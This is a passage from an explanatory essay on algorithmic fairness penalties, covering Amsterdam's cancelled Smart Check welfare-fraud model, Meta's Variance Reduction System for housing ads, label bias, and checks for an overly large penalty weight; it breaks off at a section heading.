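Rutger Groot Wassink, who was responsible for social affairs in the city government, told the council in late November 2023 that he was stopping the pilot. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify continuing with an algorithm that contained "enormous bias". De Koning and others on the team disagreed. They accepted that they could not rule out that the model discriminated, but wanted about 12 more months to test and refine it. The city put the cost at roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

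Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that cancelling the model sent applicants back to caseworkers whose errors also fell more on women and Dutch nationals. This is a fair objection to calling the cancellation a victory for fairness. But the model's detection record was reason enough to cancel it, because it led to more people being investigated without being noticeably better at choosing whom to investigate.

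### Why did the gaps reverse?

The excess of flags is the easier part to explain. More than half of the training cases were positive, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people in practice. A model trained on the first mixture overstates risk in the second. If 7% is roughly the true base rate, and positive and negative cases otherwise look the same in both settings, a score can be corrected by converting it to odds:

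$$\frac{0.56}{0.44} \times \frac{0.07}{0.93} \approx 0.096$$

On these assumptions, a person at the threshold had odds of 0.096, or about a 9% chance, of being worth investigating. A score of about 0.94 would have corresponded to a real probability of 56%. Lighthouse Reports also concludes that the threshold was probably too low and notes that raising it would have been easy. But a low threshold adds false alarms in every group, so it does not explain why some groups had more of them than others.

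The reweighting is an obvious possible cause of the reversal by nationality, since it deliberately lowered the scores of people who resembled non-Western applicants. It may have lowered them too much for the people who applied in 2023. The figures for men and women make this explanation less convincing. The city corrected only for nationality, yet the reweighted model wrongly flagged men more often in the earlier tests and women more often in the pilot. Something other than the reweighting must have changed, and that change could also have reversed the nationality gap.

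One possible explanation for the pilot's results is the mix of applicants, and another is the staff who decided which flags were wrong. The groups with more wrongful flags in the pilot were the ones that caseworkers had wrongly flagged more often before it, so human judgement may have shaped the results as well as the labels.

Chance could also have played a part. Suppose, for illustration, that the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and that the model wrongly flagged 72 men and 88 women. Women would have been wrongly flagged 22% more often than men, but the 95% confidence interval would run from 9% less often to 64% more often.

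Smart Check shows that a fairness gap can close in testing and reopen in use, but it does not show that the correction caused the gap to reopen. The published comparison is between the reweighted model on pilot applications and the original model on earlier applications, so both the model and the applicants differ. Comparing the two models on the same pilot applications would help most.

The data have other limits. Privacy law prevented the city from releasing individual records, so Lighthouse Reports designed the tests and the city returned totals. The city could not reproduce its original split between training and test data, and its figures for the reweighted model did not exactly match those in its own bias report. Accounts of the pilot also differ. Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, which ruled out a direct comparison, while the Pulitzer Center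 says a person reviewed each application at the same time.

The city has told reporters that its bias analysis did not consider whether applicants had children. It also says that its welfare policy has long favoured trust over punishment, but that national law limits what a municipality can do. Its entry in the Algorithm Register lists Smart Check as "out of use", yet still includes claims from before the pilot that the model is fairer and more effective than staff.

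### Meta's Variance Reduction System

Meta's fairness metric came from a legal settlement, whereas Amsterdam chose its own and could drop the project when the results disappointed. In June 2022 the US government alleged that Meta's system for delivering housing advertisements discriminated by race, sex and other protected characteristics. According to the Justice Department's case summary, *United States v. Meta Platforms*, Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum, and agreed to build what became the Variance Reduction System (VRS). Meta later voluntarily extended the VRS to employment and credit advertisements.

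Advertisements on Meta's platforms compete in an auction each time a user could see one. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that decides the winner:

$$\text{total value} = \text{bid} \times \text{estimated action rate} + \text{quality score}$$

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that the user will do what the advertiser wants, such as clicking. These predictions can steer a housing advertisement towards one group even if the advertiser targets everyone. VRS measures who has seen the advertisement so far and raises or lowers the bid for each new viewer to bring the audience closer to a target mix. A high score here can benefit users by giving them a chance to see an opportunity, whereas a flag from Smart Check leads to an investigation.

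The target mix comes from the eligible audience, meaning the users who fit the advertiser's criteria and have recently seen any advertisement on Meta. Each group's target share is its share of all the impressions (showings of any advertisement) that the eligible audience received in the previous 30 days. The settlement's measure of unfairness, called variance, is

$$\text{variance} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_g \left|\,\text{target share}_g - \text{actual share}_g\,\right|$$

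If the target is 50% men and 50% women and the actual audience is 40% men and 60% women, the variance is 10%. Meta estimates each user's race from their surname and postcode.

A compliance target then sets how many advertisements must stay within a variance limit. In a letter to the court, the Justice Department (2023) listed targets that rose over the first year. These are the ones for housing advertisements with more than 1,000 impressions:

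| | Sex: by April 2023 | Sex: by December 2023 | Race: by April 2023 | Race: by December 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of 10% or less | 82.6% | 91.7% | 72.2% | 81.0% |
| Variance of 5% or less | 73.2% | 84.5% | 54.3% | 61.0% |

### Ways to meet the target

A 10% limit is looser than it sounds. An audience of 40% men and 60% women passes, although women receive 50% more impressions than men. Small groups have even less protection. A group with a target share of 12% could receive only 2% of the impressions and the advertisement could still pass, depending on how the rest were divided among the other groups.

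Imana and colleagues also point out that the formula counts impressions rather than reach, the number of different people who see an advertisement. Showing an advertisement once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman counts as perfect equality by this measure. They add that the settlement permits levelling down, since it doesn't stop the total number of impressions from falling.

The compliance targets count advertisements, regardless of their size. Meta could therefore meet the 81% target for race without adjusting the largest 19% of advertisements. Imana and colleagues examined nearly 33,000 political advertisements, for which Meta publishes data, and found that the largest 19% accounted for 79% of all impressions. Impressions may be distributed differently among housing advertisements. Imana and colleagues say the rules allow Meta to leave out the largest advertisements, but they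 present no evidence that it did.

The official checks might not reveal any of this. The reviewer, Guidehouse, recalculates variance from data that Meta supplies, and those data do not show what advertisers pay. Meta also proposes and pays the reviewer, subject to the Justice Department's consent.

### Thirty-six pairs of advertisements

Imana and colleagues tested VRS as ordinary advertisers. They ran two copies of the same advertisement and declared one as a housing advertisement to switch VRS on. They used six advertisements for things other than housing, because running a housing advertisement undeclared would have broken Meta's rules. The six were for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product, which they thought might reach a skewed audience. They tested each advertisement on three audiences, once for race and once for gender, which made 36 pairs. Each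 copy ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20 and received about 1,500 impressions. The audiences came from North Carolina voter records, with equal numbers of Black and white people and of men and women.

VRS met the settlement's requirements. It reduced variance by race from above 10% in all 18 pairs to below 10% in all 18, and to below 5% in 15 of them. Variance by gender needed less correction because it was already below 5% in 15 of the 18 pairs without VRS.

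Imana and colleagues could not see Meta's target shares, so they estimated them from the average audience of the VRS copies. This is somewhat circular, because ads will tend to look close to a target calculated from their own average. However, a separate check supports the estimate. The average audience was 42% Black and 58% white, and the people Meta had matched to accounts were about 43% Black and 57% white.

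Despite the improvement, the copies with VRS on average reached 9.8% fewer people and cost 12.0% more per 1,000 people reached. These two findings are nearly the same, since spending a fixed $20 budget on fewer people means spending more on each.

A higher cost does not by itself mean failure. Suppose it costs $10 to reach 1,000 women and $15 to reach 1,000 men. If 70% of the audience is women, a $20 budget reaches about 1,220 women and 520 men. If the audience is split equally, the same budget reaches 800 of each, which is 8% fewer people in total but about 280 more men. An advertiser who wants to reach men could reasonably accept the smaller total.

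The hair-product advertisement, which tended to reach Black women, produced a worse result. In four of its six pairs, turning VRS on meant the advertisement reached fewer people in both groups being compared. In a fifth, one group lost many viewers without a matching gain for the other. These figures come from a corrected version of the paper, after Imana and colleagues found an error in the original results for men. The figures are the evaluation's most direct evidence of levelling down, but they cover one product over single days, and VRS moved the advertisement away from Black women. A housing advertisement that started out skewed towards white users might give a different result.

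The experiment has other weaknesses. The two copies ran on separate audiences to keep them from bidding against each other, so they may have faced different competition. Declaring an advertisement as housing also triggers Meta's targeting restrictions, although both copies used the same targeting settings. Because VRS takes a few hours to start working, a one-day campaign may not show how it performs over several weeks.

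### Was the lost exposure necessary?

To find out whether VRS was an expensive way to balance an audience, Imana and colleagues compared it with a much simpler method. They split the $20 into four $5 campaigns, for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. In another 36 comparisons, the split campaigns reached more people than VRS in the vast majority of cases, for each racial and gender group, and at a lower cost per person.

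Equal budgets do not guarantee equal impressions, and most advertisers don't know the race of the people they want to reach. Imana and colleagues suggest that Meta could split the budget for advertisers, using the estimates it already makes for VRS. Even so, the result suggests that much of the lost exposure was waste, as with the random top-up in the fraud example.

VRS also worked much less well for employment and credit advertisements, which the settlement did not cover. Without VRS, the audience for the hair-product advertisement was 60–65% Black. Declaring it as housing reduced this to 43–44%, but declaring it as employment or credit reduced it only to 55–60%, and variance stayed above 10%. One advertisement tested on three audiences is weak evidence about two categories, but it suggests that Meta was tuning VRS to the legal target and that people should not assume similar performance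 elsewhere.

Writing for the advocacy group Upturn, Ebadolahi (2025) bases a set of minimum standards on these findings in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*. The standards include measuring reach, covering small campaigns as well as large ones, and keeping any extra cost to advertisers visible and as low as possible. Ebadolahi adds that VRS does not address disability, national origin or combinations of characteristics.

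When it launched VRS, Meta (2023) described a narrower aim, which was to make the audience that sees an advertisement "more closely" reflect the eligible audience. The evaluation indicates that VRS did this for housing advertisements. Whether VRS counts as a Goodhart failure therefore depends on the goal. If the goal was a proportionate audience, VRS achieved it, but with larger drawbacks than necessary. If the goal was for more people from underserved groups to see opportunities, lower variance was a poor measure of success.

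It is unclear whether VRS is still running. The settlement and the court's oversight were due to end on 27 June 2026. Meta's *Special Ad Categories*, updated a month earlier, still requires advertisers to declare housing, employment and financial advertisements, but it does not mention VRS.

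## When does a stronger fairness penalty improve detection?

A fall in measured accuracy is a real loss only if the labels are right, and often they are not. Amsterdam's labels, for example, could reflect investigators' subjective judgement. If the labels are wrong about one group, a detector can become more accurate even as it matches them less often.

Suppose a group of 1,000 people contains 100 true frauds, but the records list 160, because investigators wrongly recorded 60 innocent people. A detector fitted perfectly to the records flags all 160, making no measured errors and 60 real ones. The same detector flags only 10% of another group, so the developer adds a parity penalty, which cuts the flags here to 100. The result depends on which 60 flags disappear:

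| | No penalty | Penalty, if true frauds rank first | Penalty, if true and false records look alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags | 160 | 100 | 100 |
| True frauds flagged | 100 | 100 | 62.5 on average |
| Innocent people flagged | 60 | 0 | 37.5 on average |
| Measured errors | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Real errors | 60 | 0 | 75 on average |

The two penalised versions have identical measured errors, so the developer cannot tell from the records which one has happened. With 100 flags, each missed fraud also means one innocent person flagged, so the penalty reduces real errors only if more than 70 of the remaining flags are true frauds. That is plausible if the false records came from something linked to the group, such as a postcode where investigators were quick to record fraud, because the penalty makes the detector rely less on that information. If the 60 innocent people look just like true frauds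 in the data, no penalty can help the detector tell them from true frauds.

Even in the favourable case, a stronger penalty improves detection only until 100 flags remain, because every further cut misses a true fraud. If the other group's flag rate were 5%, full parity would leave 50 flags and 50 real errors, which is slightly better than no penalty but much worse than stopping at 100 flags. Measured errors rise by one for every flag removed, both before and after that best point.

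### Which metrics survive biased labels?

*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) found that label bias, introduced by changing some of a disadvantaged group's positive training labels to negative, harmed fairness more than under-representing the group in the data did.

The best-known positive result comes from *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019), which studies records that wrongly mark some of one group's positives as negative. It proves that, under conditions including limited label noise and a large other group, the most accurate detector that satisfies equal opportunity on the biased data is also the most accurate on the true labels. Under those conditions, the constraint is worth imposing for accuracy alone. Statistical parity and equalised odds do not work under such broad conditions.

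Equal opportunity does better because it compares only true-positive rates, which stay accurate when records miss frauds at random. Suppose the records miss 40 of a group's 100 true frauds in this way. A perfect detector catches all 60 recorded frauds, so its measured true-positive rate is correctly 100%. But it also flags 40 of the 940 people whom the records list as innocent, so its measured false-positive rate is 4.3% when the real one is zero. Equalised odds also compares false-positive rates, so it would penalise the detector for these apparent errors.

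In the opening example the records err the other way, listing 60 innocent people as frauds. A perfect detector flags only 100 of the 160 recorded frauds, so this time its measured true-positive rate is wrong, at 62.5%, and its measured false-positive rate is correct, at zero. An equal-opportunity penalty could then penalise the detector for appearing to miss fraud in the group, and push it to flag innocent people. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (2023) gives the general rule for this kind of bias: the measured rates are weighted mixtures of the true ones. A developer therefore needs to know which way the records err before choosing a metric.

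### Fairness and accuracy on simulated labels

Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019), in *Unlocking Fairness*, tested the idea by simulation, which gave them both the true labels and the biased ones. In one experiment, they treated the COMPAS reoffending records as correct, sampled them so that both groups had the same base rate, and then added bias to the labels. One of their fairness penalties was the squared difference between the groups' average predicted probabilities. Fairer detectors looked less accurate when scored against the biased labels, as in most of the literature, but were more accurate when scored against the original labels. This advantage grew with the amount of label bias.

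The experiment can be criticised for assuming its conclusion, since it makes the truth satisfy parity and then finds that parity helps. Wick and colleagues point out that a random detector also satisfies parity, so better accuracy did not follow automatically. Even so, the improvement depends heavily on equal base rates, as it did for FairOD and the CelebA detector. When Wick and colleagues used COMPAS data with the real difference in base rates left in, the fair detectors were less accurate on the original labels than the ordinary detector until the label bias was large enough.

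This seems to me the crux of the matter, and the opening example shows the same thing.

With true frauds ranked first and the other group's rate at 5%, the real difference between the groups is five points and the records exaggerate it by six, so full parity helps slightly. If the exaggeration were smaller than the real difference, parity would do more harm than the biased records.

Wick and colleagues also biased the selection of the training data so that it contained too few positive cases from the protected group. A penalty computed on those data overcompensated and made the detector unfair to the other group, and accuracy fell on both sets of labels. Computing the penalty on a large sample of the whole population avoided this. The sample could be unlabelled because measuring parity doesn't require labels. NeurIPS (2019) accepted the paper, and its review summary reported enthusiasm for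 the ideas but dissatisfaction with the experiments. *How to be fair?* (2024) re-examined the results and found that reweighting the training data, the remedy Amsterdam used, corrects selection bias but not label bias.

### When cost stands in for need

The best-documented case of a biased label comes from American health care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial detector that selected patients for extra care. It predicted each patient's future health-care costs, and hospitals treated high predicted cost as high need. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had less access to care. At the score that triggered automatic referral, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared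 with 3.8 for white patients.

Obermeyer and colleagues then simulated a fairer referral list by replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the threshold were equally ill. The Black share of the list rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The new list would have looked less accurate when measured against costs.

Changing the detector's label worked much better than adding a fairness penalty would have. When Obermeyer and colleagues trained their own models, switching the label from total costs to the number of active chronic conditions raised the Black share of the highest-risk group from 14.1% to 26.7%. A parity penalty would have reduced the Black share of flagged patients, because only about 12% of the patients in the study were Black and they were already over-represented among those flagged. An equal-opportunity penalty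 computed on costs would have compared expensive patients only with each other and missed the problem.

### Experiments with corrected labels

Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024), in *ABCFair*, trained detectors on human annotators' guesses of 856 students' exam results. Researchers had primed the annotators to be biased against male students, and the data set also contains the actual results. Fairer detectors were less accurate when tested against other guesses but more accurate when tested against the actual results. The methods with the best trade-off between fairness and accuracy on the guesses did worse on the actual results, so developers who choose a method by its measured trade-off may choose badly. Defrance and colleagues warn, however, that data sets with both a biased label and a better one are rare and often small.

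Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues (2025), in *ProbLog4Fairness*, used the same students to test an alternative to penalties, which is to model the label errors directly. The detector predicts the true label, and a short logic program converts this into a prediction of the recorded one. In the opening example, investigators wrongly recorded 60 of 900 innocent people, or 6.7%. If *h* is the predicted probability of true fraud, the probability of a recorded fraud is

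$$h + 0.067\,(1-h)$$

Training compares this second number with the records, so the detector can match them without treating every recorded fraud as real.

On the exam results, this method had a higher F1 score (which combines precision and the true-positive rate) than methods that aimed at parity or removed gender from the data. Those methods misleadingly appeared to do better on the biased labels. In simulations where the groups truly differed, they wrongly forced the gap to zero, while modelling the errors removed only the part of the gap that came from bias.

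However, the method requires knowing the error rates. Adriaensen and colleagues assumed these were known for the students, and they explain that a model cannot reliably learn the error rates and the true labels together. A small sample with corrected labels can provide an estimate, and modest errors in that estimate did little harm in simulations. They also tested the method on CelebA photographs, using a cleaned version of the label for whether a person's mouth was slightly open. Training on the clean labels improved F1 by about 10% over training on the originals. Modelling the errors recovered part of that gain, and more of it when the program allowed for three sources of error at once.

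A fairness method may not help even when the labels are biased. *Fair Bayesian Data Selection via Generalized Discrepancy Measures* (2025) added label bias to a set of face photographs and tested FairBatch, which adjusts how often each group appears during training. At the higher bias level, FairBatch was 72% accurate, compared with 77% for ordinary training, and both had a parity gap of 25 points.

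### People whom nobody investigated

An organisation usually learns the true outcome only for people it investigates, which researchers call the selective labels problem. If a fairness penalty moves flags to people who have not been investigated, a developer who counts those people as innocent will measure a loss of accuracy, no matter how many of them committed fraud.

Suppose that, out of 1,000 people, staff checked 50 of the 100 who looked suspicious and found 20 frauds, then checked ten of the other 900 and found one. Without further assumptions, the total number of frauds could be anything from 21 to 961. If the people they checked were typical of others who looked equally suspicious, each of the 20 frauds represents two in the suspicious group, and the one found among the other 900 represents 90, which gives an estimate of 130. One more fraud among the ten would have raised the estimate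 to 220. *Don't Throw it Away!* (2022) warns that this kind of correction becomes unstable when the chance of observing a label is small.

Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, work out what a developer can still learn about the trade-off frontier. Their first result makes no assumption about how staff chose whom to investigate. Here they measure accuracy by the share of correct decisions and fairness by parity, then test whether any possible set of missing outcomes would put the current detector on the frontier. If none would, they construct a single replacement that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are.

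Some decisions are clearly wrong even with gaps in the data. If 100 people have identical records, and staff found fraud in 60 of the 80 they investigated, then most of the 100 committed fraud even if the other 20 are all innocent. A detector that leaves all 100 unflagged would be more accurate if it flagged them.

The second result locates the frontier itself, but it needs two assumptions. Among people with the same recorded features, those whom staff investigated must be typical of the rest, and everybody must have had some chance of being investigated. The first assumption fails if caseworkers act on suspicions they do not record. In their October 2026 draft, Liu and colleagues leave applications to real data for later.

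### Regularisation

A penalty can also help when the labels are correct. Developers counter overfitting with regularisation, which makes a model fit its training data slightly less closely to improve its results on new data. Wick and colleagues note an earlier suggestion that a fairness constraint could also reduce overfitting by limiting the model's complexity.

In *Enhancing Fairness of Visual Attribute Predictors*, Hänel, Kumar and colleagues (2022) found results that fit this explanation. They trained networks to sort face photographs from the UTKFace collection into three age groups, and penalised differences in how well the networks performed for each sex or ethnicity. They measured performance by intersection over union, which is the number of people the network correctly places in an age group divided by the number who belong to that group or are placed in it. They tried 60 values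 of λ between 0.1 and 1,000, and within a certain range both fairness and accuracy were better than the original network's.

Outside that range, the results differed. For ethnicity, where the original network was rather unfair, a larger λ increased fairness but reduced accuracy. For sex, where the network was already reasonably fair, a larger λ reduced both. On photographs of skin lesions, the effect of λ looked random. The UTKFace test set had only about 2,000 images, and the penalised networks continued training from the original one, so chance and extra training may explain some of the gains.

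Hänel and colleagues also show how such a penalty can affect a network's confidence. Moving every predicted probability towards 0.5 narrows the measured differences between groups without changing any decision, much as shrinking the logits reduces covariance. The penalty therefore favours less confident predictions, which helps an overconfident network but harms one whose probabilities were already accurate.

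Intersection over union, like equalised odds but unlike parity, never penalises a perfect classifier, so a good network can reduce the penalty by making fewer mistakes.

### Is the trade-off a myth?

In *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research*, Cooper and Abrams (2021) criticised researchers for assuming that fairness and accuracy are inherently opposed. Cofone (2025), a law professor at Oxford, goes further in a draft titled *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI* and calls the general trade-off a myth. A model predicts something measurable, such as arrest, in place of what people care about, such as reoffending. Police arrest Black suspects more readily than white ones, so a detector that predicts arrests less accurately might predict crimes better. On this view, the rise in violent crime that Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated would result from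 fairness in Broward County may partly reflect biased records.

Cofone argues that a real trade-off between fairness and accuracy requires three conditions. The fairness metric must not incorporate accuracy, the label must closely track the real goal, and the label must be unbiased. Skin-cancer detection under a parity requirement could meet all three, because biopsies give reliable labels and melanoma is more common in people with lighter skin. Cofone considers such cases uncommon.

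The first condition is wrong as stated. Cofone holds that equal opportunity and equalised odds cannot conflict with accuracy because they are defined by error rates. But they require equal error rates, which need not be low ones, and the earlier lottery satisfied equalised odds by missing 40 more cases in group A. Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, give a cleaner counterexample in which all the labels are correct. In both groups, half the people are true cases, with scores that average 4. The others average 0 in the privileged group and 1 in the unprivileged group, so the unprivileged group's cases are harder to tell apart. All the scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, which gives these rates:

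| | Privileged: true-positive rate | Privileged: errors | Unprivileged: true-positive rate | Unprivileged: errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best threshold for each group | 97.7% | 2.3% | 93.3% | 6.7% |
| Equal opportunity by lowering the unprivileged group's threshold | 97.7% | 2.3% | 97.7% | 9.1% |
| Equal opportunity by raising the privileged group's threshold | 93.3% | 3.7% | 93.3% | 6.7% |

Either way, one group's accuracy falls and the other's stays the same.

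Dutta and colleagues also prove that there is always some ideal population in which the fair detector is the most accurate one. In this example, the unprivileged group's other members would also average 0 in that population. Because such a population always exists, its existence is not evidence that the real population resembles it. Their more practical result is that collecting a new feature makes a group's cases easier to separate if and only if the feature adds information about the outcome. Adding a second score to the example lowers the unprivileged group's lowest possible error rate from 6.7% to 5.7%.

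The second condition does not distinguish bias from random noise. Random noise makes the accuracy lost to a penalty look smaller than it is. Suppose 20% of all labels are wrong at random. A detector with real accuracy *a* then has a measured accuracy of 0.2 + 0.6*a*, so a real loss of ten points appears as a loss of six.

Cofone's third condition is the important one, and the evidence from Wick, Obermeyer and Defrance and their colleagues supports it. If the labels may be biased, a developer cannot infer a real loss from a measured one. Gains are just as uncertain, because a developer who does not know which way the labels err, or by how much, has little reason to expect a penalty to correct for the errors. Cofone concedes in a footnote that a fairness adjustment could under-correct or over-correct, depending on its size and the size of the bias. λ sets the size of a fairness penalty's adjustment,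 so a penalty can over-correct even when it adjusts in the right direction.

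## How can one tell that the penalty weight is too high?

No single number shows that λ is too high. The measured gap usually keeps shrinking even past that point, and with biased labels, measured accuracy can fall while real detection improves. A developer therefore needs several tests. Most are easy to run but can only suggest a problem. An audit, in which people establish the true outcomes, takes more work but is the only test that measures detection directly.

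An invented example illustrates the tests. A fraud detector screens 10,000 people in each of two groups and flags the 1,000 with the highest scores, because the organisation can investigate only that many. Group A contains 800 frauds and group B contains 600, but the training records also list some innocent people in A as frauds. The developer penalises the gap between the groups' flag rates and tries five values of the penalty weight, λ. The audited rows show what a complete and careful investigation would find.

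| | λ = 0 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 | λ = 10 | λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags in A / B | 700 / 300 | 640 / 360 | 580 / 420 | 520 / 480 | 500 / 500 |
| Flag-rate gap (points) | 4.0 | 2.8 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Gap among next year's applicants (points) | 4.1 | 3.0 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| Precision according to the records | 68% | 67% | 64% | 55% | 27% |
| Audited precision | 55% | 59% | 62% | 54% | 24% |
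| Audited frauds found in A / B | 350 / 200 | 352 / 238 | 348 / 272 | 286 / 254 | 125 / 115 |
| Audited true-positive rate in A / B | 43.8% / 33.3% | 44.0% / 39.7% | 43.5% / 45.3% | 35.8% / 42.3% | 15.6% / 19.2% |
| B's original 300 flags that remain | 300 | 294 | 280 | 190 | 85 |

Without the audit, the developer could easily choose too large a λ. Suppose the selection score gives equal weight to recorded precision and to the share of the original gap removed. The five scores are 0.34, 0.49, 0.62, 0.73 and 0.64, so the developer would choose λ = 10. That detector finds 80 fewer frauds than the one at λ = 1 and 10 fewer than the one with no penalty.

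### Sweep λ and plot the results

The developer should start by training at λ = 0 and at values spread over several orders of magnitude, then add values between any two that give very different results. Each value needs several runs, with different random seeds and data splits. The developer then plots each run's gap on held-out data against its performance.

Plotting performance against the fairness achieved is more informative than plotting it against the penalty weight λ, because λ has no natural units. On such a plot, a range where λ has no effect shows up as a cluster of points, a dent in the trade-off frontier shows up as a jump between points, and a failed run shows up as a point far from the rest.

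Repeated runs show whether an effect is larger than chance. For *Bias Begins with Data*, Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025) trained 5,440 models, running seven fairness methods and an ordinary logistic regression with five seeds each on 136 combinations of a data set and protected attributes. The fairness methods often changed a score by 0.01 or less, and their ranking varied considerably from case to case. In the invented example, chance could move the flag-rate gap by about 0.6 points either way, so the gaps at λ = 10 and λ = 100 are hard to tell apart.

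The unpenalised detector needs as much tuning as the others. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) found that a well-tuned ordinary model could match or beat specialised fairness methods, and that trade-offs were pronounced for methods that add a penalty. If the model at λ = 0 is poorly tuned, evaluators can credit the penalty with gains that ordinary tuning would have produced.

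A sweep of the penalty weight λ cannot reveal an error that every run shares, such as biased labels. Here the recorded precision falls from the first step, which hides the real improvement up to λ = 1. The sweep also leaves the other design choices fixed, so some researchers use multiverse analysis as well.

### Report each group's own rates

For every λ, the developer should report each group's flag rate, true-positive rate, false-positive rate, precision and number of true cases. Chen and colleagues could tell an exchange between groups from levelling down only because they reported such rates separately.

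When λ rises from 10 to 100, the gap in true-positive rates falls from 6.6 points to 3.5, but the rates also fall, from 35.8% to 15.6% in A and from 42.3% to 19.2% in B. Detection is much worse for both groups, and the gap is smaller partly because both rates are lower.

Precision and false-positive rates help show whether a higher true-positive rate reflects better detection or just more flags. Wrong labels can make these three rates misleading, but not the flag rate. All four are unreliable in a small group.

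### Compare the detector with trivial ones

A penalised detector should do better than random decisions, the same answer for every case, and a deliberately degraded copy of the original model. Researchers do not always check this. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022) surveyed 308 publications that benchmarked such methods and found that 254 compared them with the original model. That comparison cannot show whether a crude change would have achieved the same fairness with less loss of accuracy.

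Fairea, which Max Hort and colleagues presented at the software-engineering conference ESEC/FSE (2021), turns the damaged copy into a baseline. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers*, describe the procedure, which amounts to this:

1. Train the original model and measure its performance and fairness gap.
2. Choose 10% of its predictions at random, replace them with the most common label and measure again. Do the same for 20%, 30% and so on up to 100%, and average over many repetitions.
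3. Plot the results and join them into a line. It runs from the original model to one that gives everybody the same answer and therefore has no gap.
4. Plot the model that a fairness method produced. If it has a smaller gap and worse performance than the original, check which side of the line it falls on. On the wrong side, random overwriting would have given a better trade-off.

A model can also improve on both measures, get worse on both, or gain performance while becoming less fair. Chen and colleagues tested 17 methods on eight tasks and found that fairness and performance both got worse in 25% of cases. Newer methods do better, but *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* (2025) reports that its best method beat the Fairea baseline in only 79.9% of cases.

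The baseline works poorly for rare conditions if accuracy is the performance measure. In the invented data, flagging nobody is 93% accurate and the unpenalised detector is 93.5% accurate, so the whole baseline spans half a percentage point. Chen and colleagues add measures that suit unbalanced data. They also found that Fairea cannot handle gaps in overall error rates, because a model that gives everybody the same answer still has unequal error rates when base rates differ.

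Max Hort's *Fairea* code repository includes a variant that overwrites predictions at random. For a detector with a fixed number of flags, the developer can adapt this by reassigning a share of the flags at random. Starting from the detector at λ = 0, reassigning enough flags to reduce the gap to 0.4 points would lower precision to about 12%, and removing the gap entirely would lower it to 7%. The corresponding penalised detectors achieve 54% and 24%. However, a detector can outperform random reassignment even when λ is far too large.

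Moving the thresholds of the best detector in the sweep sets a higher bar. Suppose the developer takes the detector at λ = 1, drops its 80 weakest flags in A, which include 32 frauds, and adds the next 80 people in B, who include 28. Both groups then have 500 flags, and the detector finds 616 frauds. It has a smaller flag-rate gap than the detector at λ = 10 and finds 76 more frauds. Where the law permits separate thresholds, this comparison rules out both λ = 10 and λ = 100, however much the organisation values equal flag rates. (The true-positive rates would be 39.5% and 50%, so an organisation that cares about equal opportunity would still have something to object to.)

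### Track what the penalty did not target

Before sweeping λ, the developer should list some fairness metrics and subgroups that won't be used in training or in choosing λ, and then check them at every λ in the sweep. If raising λ improves only the targeted metric, the detector may have learned to satisfy that metric's formula without becoming fairer.

Chen and colleagues, for example, tested reject option classification, which changes uncertain predictions to favour the disadvantaged group. When they tuned it for statistical parity, parity and accuracy both got worse in only 1.3% of cases. But when they measured the same method's fairness by the average gap in true-positive and false-positive rates, fairness and accuracy both got worse in 22.6% of cases. When they tuned it for that average gap instead, 17.3% of cases were worse on the gap and 32.0% were worse on parity.

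In the invented sweep, the gap in true-positive rates falls from 10.4 points to 1.8 at λ = 1, then rises to 6.6 at λ = 10. The rise coincides with the fall in audited precision. But some conflict between metrics is unavoidable when base rates differ, and when many metrics are tracked, a few will get worse by chance. The rise is therefore a reason to investigate rather than proof that λ is too high.

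### Compare rankings within each group

A fairness penalty can change the order of people within a group, whereas adjusting each group's threshold does not. The developer can detect such changes by comparing each group's ranking at λ = 0 with its ranking at higher values, especially near the top. Chen and colleagues found that methods that took performance into account, including one that keeps each group's rank order, tended to preserve performance better.

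Counting how many of the people originally flagged in group B are still flagged is often enough. B receives more flags at every step of the sweep, so if its ranking had stayed the same, all 300 of them would still be flagged. At λ = 1, 280 still are, but at λ = 10 only 190 are, even though B now has 480 flags.

A change in the ranking can make a detector better or worse. The change at λ = 1 helped, because the detector stopped relying on misleading records, but the change at λ = 10 did harm. FairOD's group-fidelity score therefore cannot show whether a detector has improved. The count is mainly useful for identifying the people whose treatment changed, so that auditors can review their cases.

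A related check asks whether similar people receive similar scores. Zhao and Ng (2026), in *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency*, compare each person's prediction with a weighted average for the people most like them:

$$\text{inconsistency}_i = \left| f(x_i) - \sum_j P_{ij}\, f(x_j) \right|$$

Here *f*(*x<sub>i</sub>*) is person *i*'s prediction, and the weights *P<sub>ij</sub>* are larger for closer neighbours and add up to 1. If the measure were applied to flags, a detector that flagged people at random would score poorly, because many flagged people would have neighbours it didn't flag. A detector that flags nobody would get a perfect score. So would anyone with no similar people in the data, because they would be compared only with themselves. Zhao and Ng therefore recommend reporting how many people have neighbours other than themselves.

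### Check whether the gap stays closed

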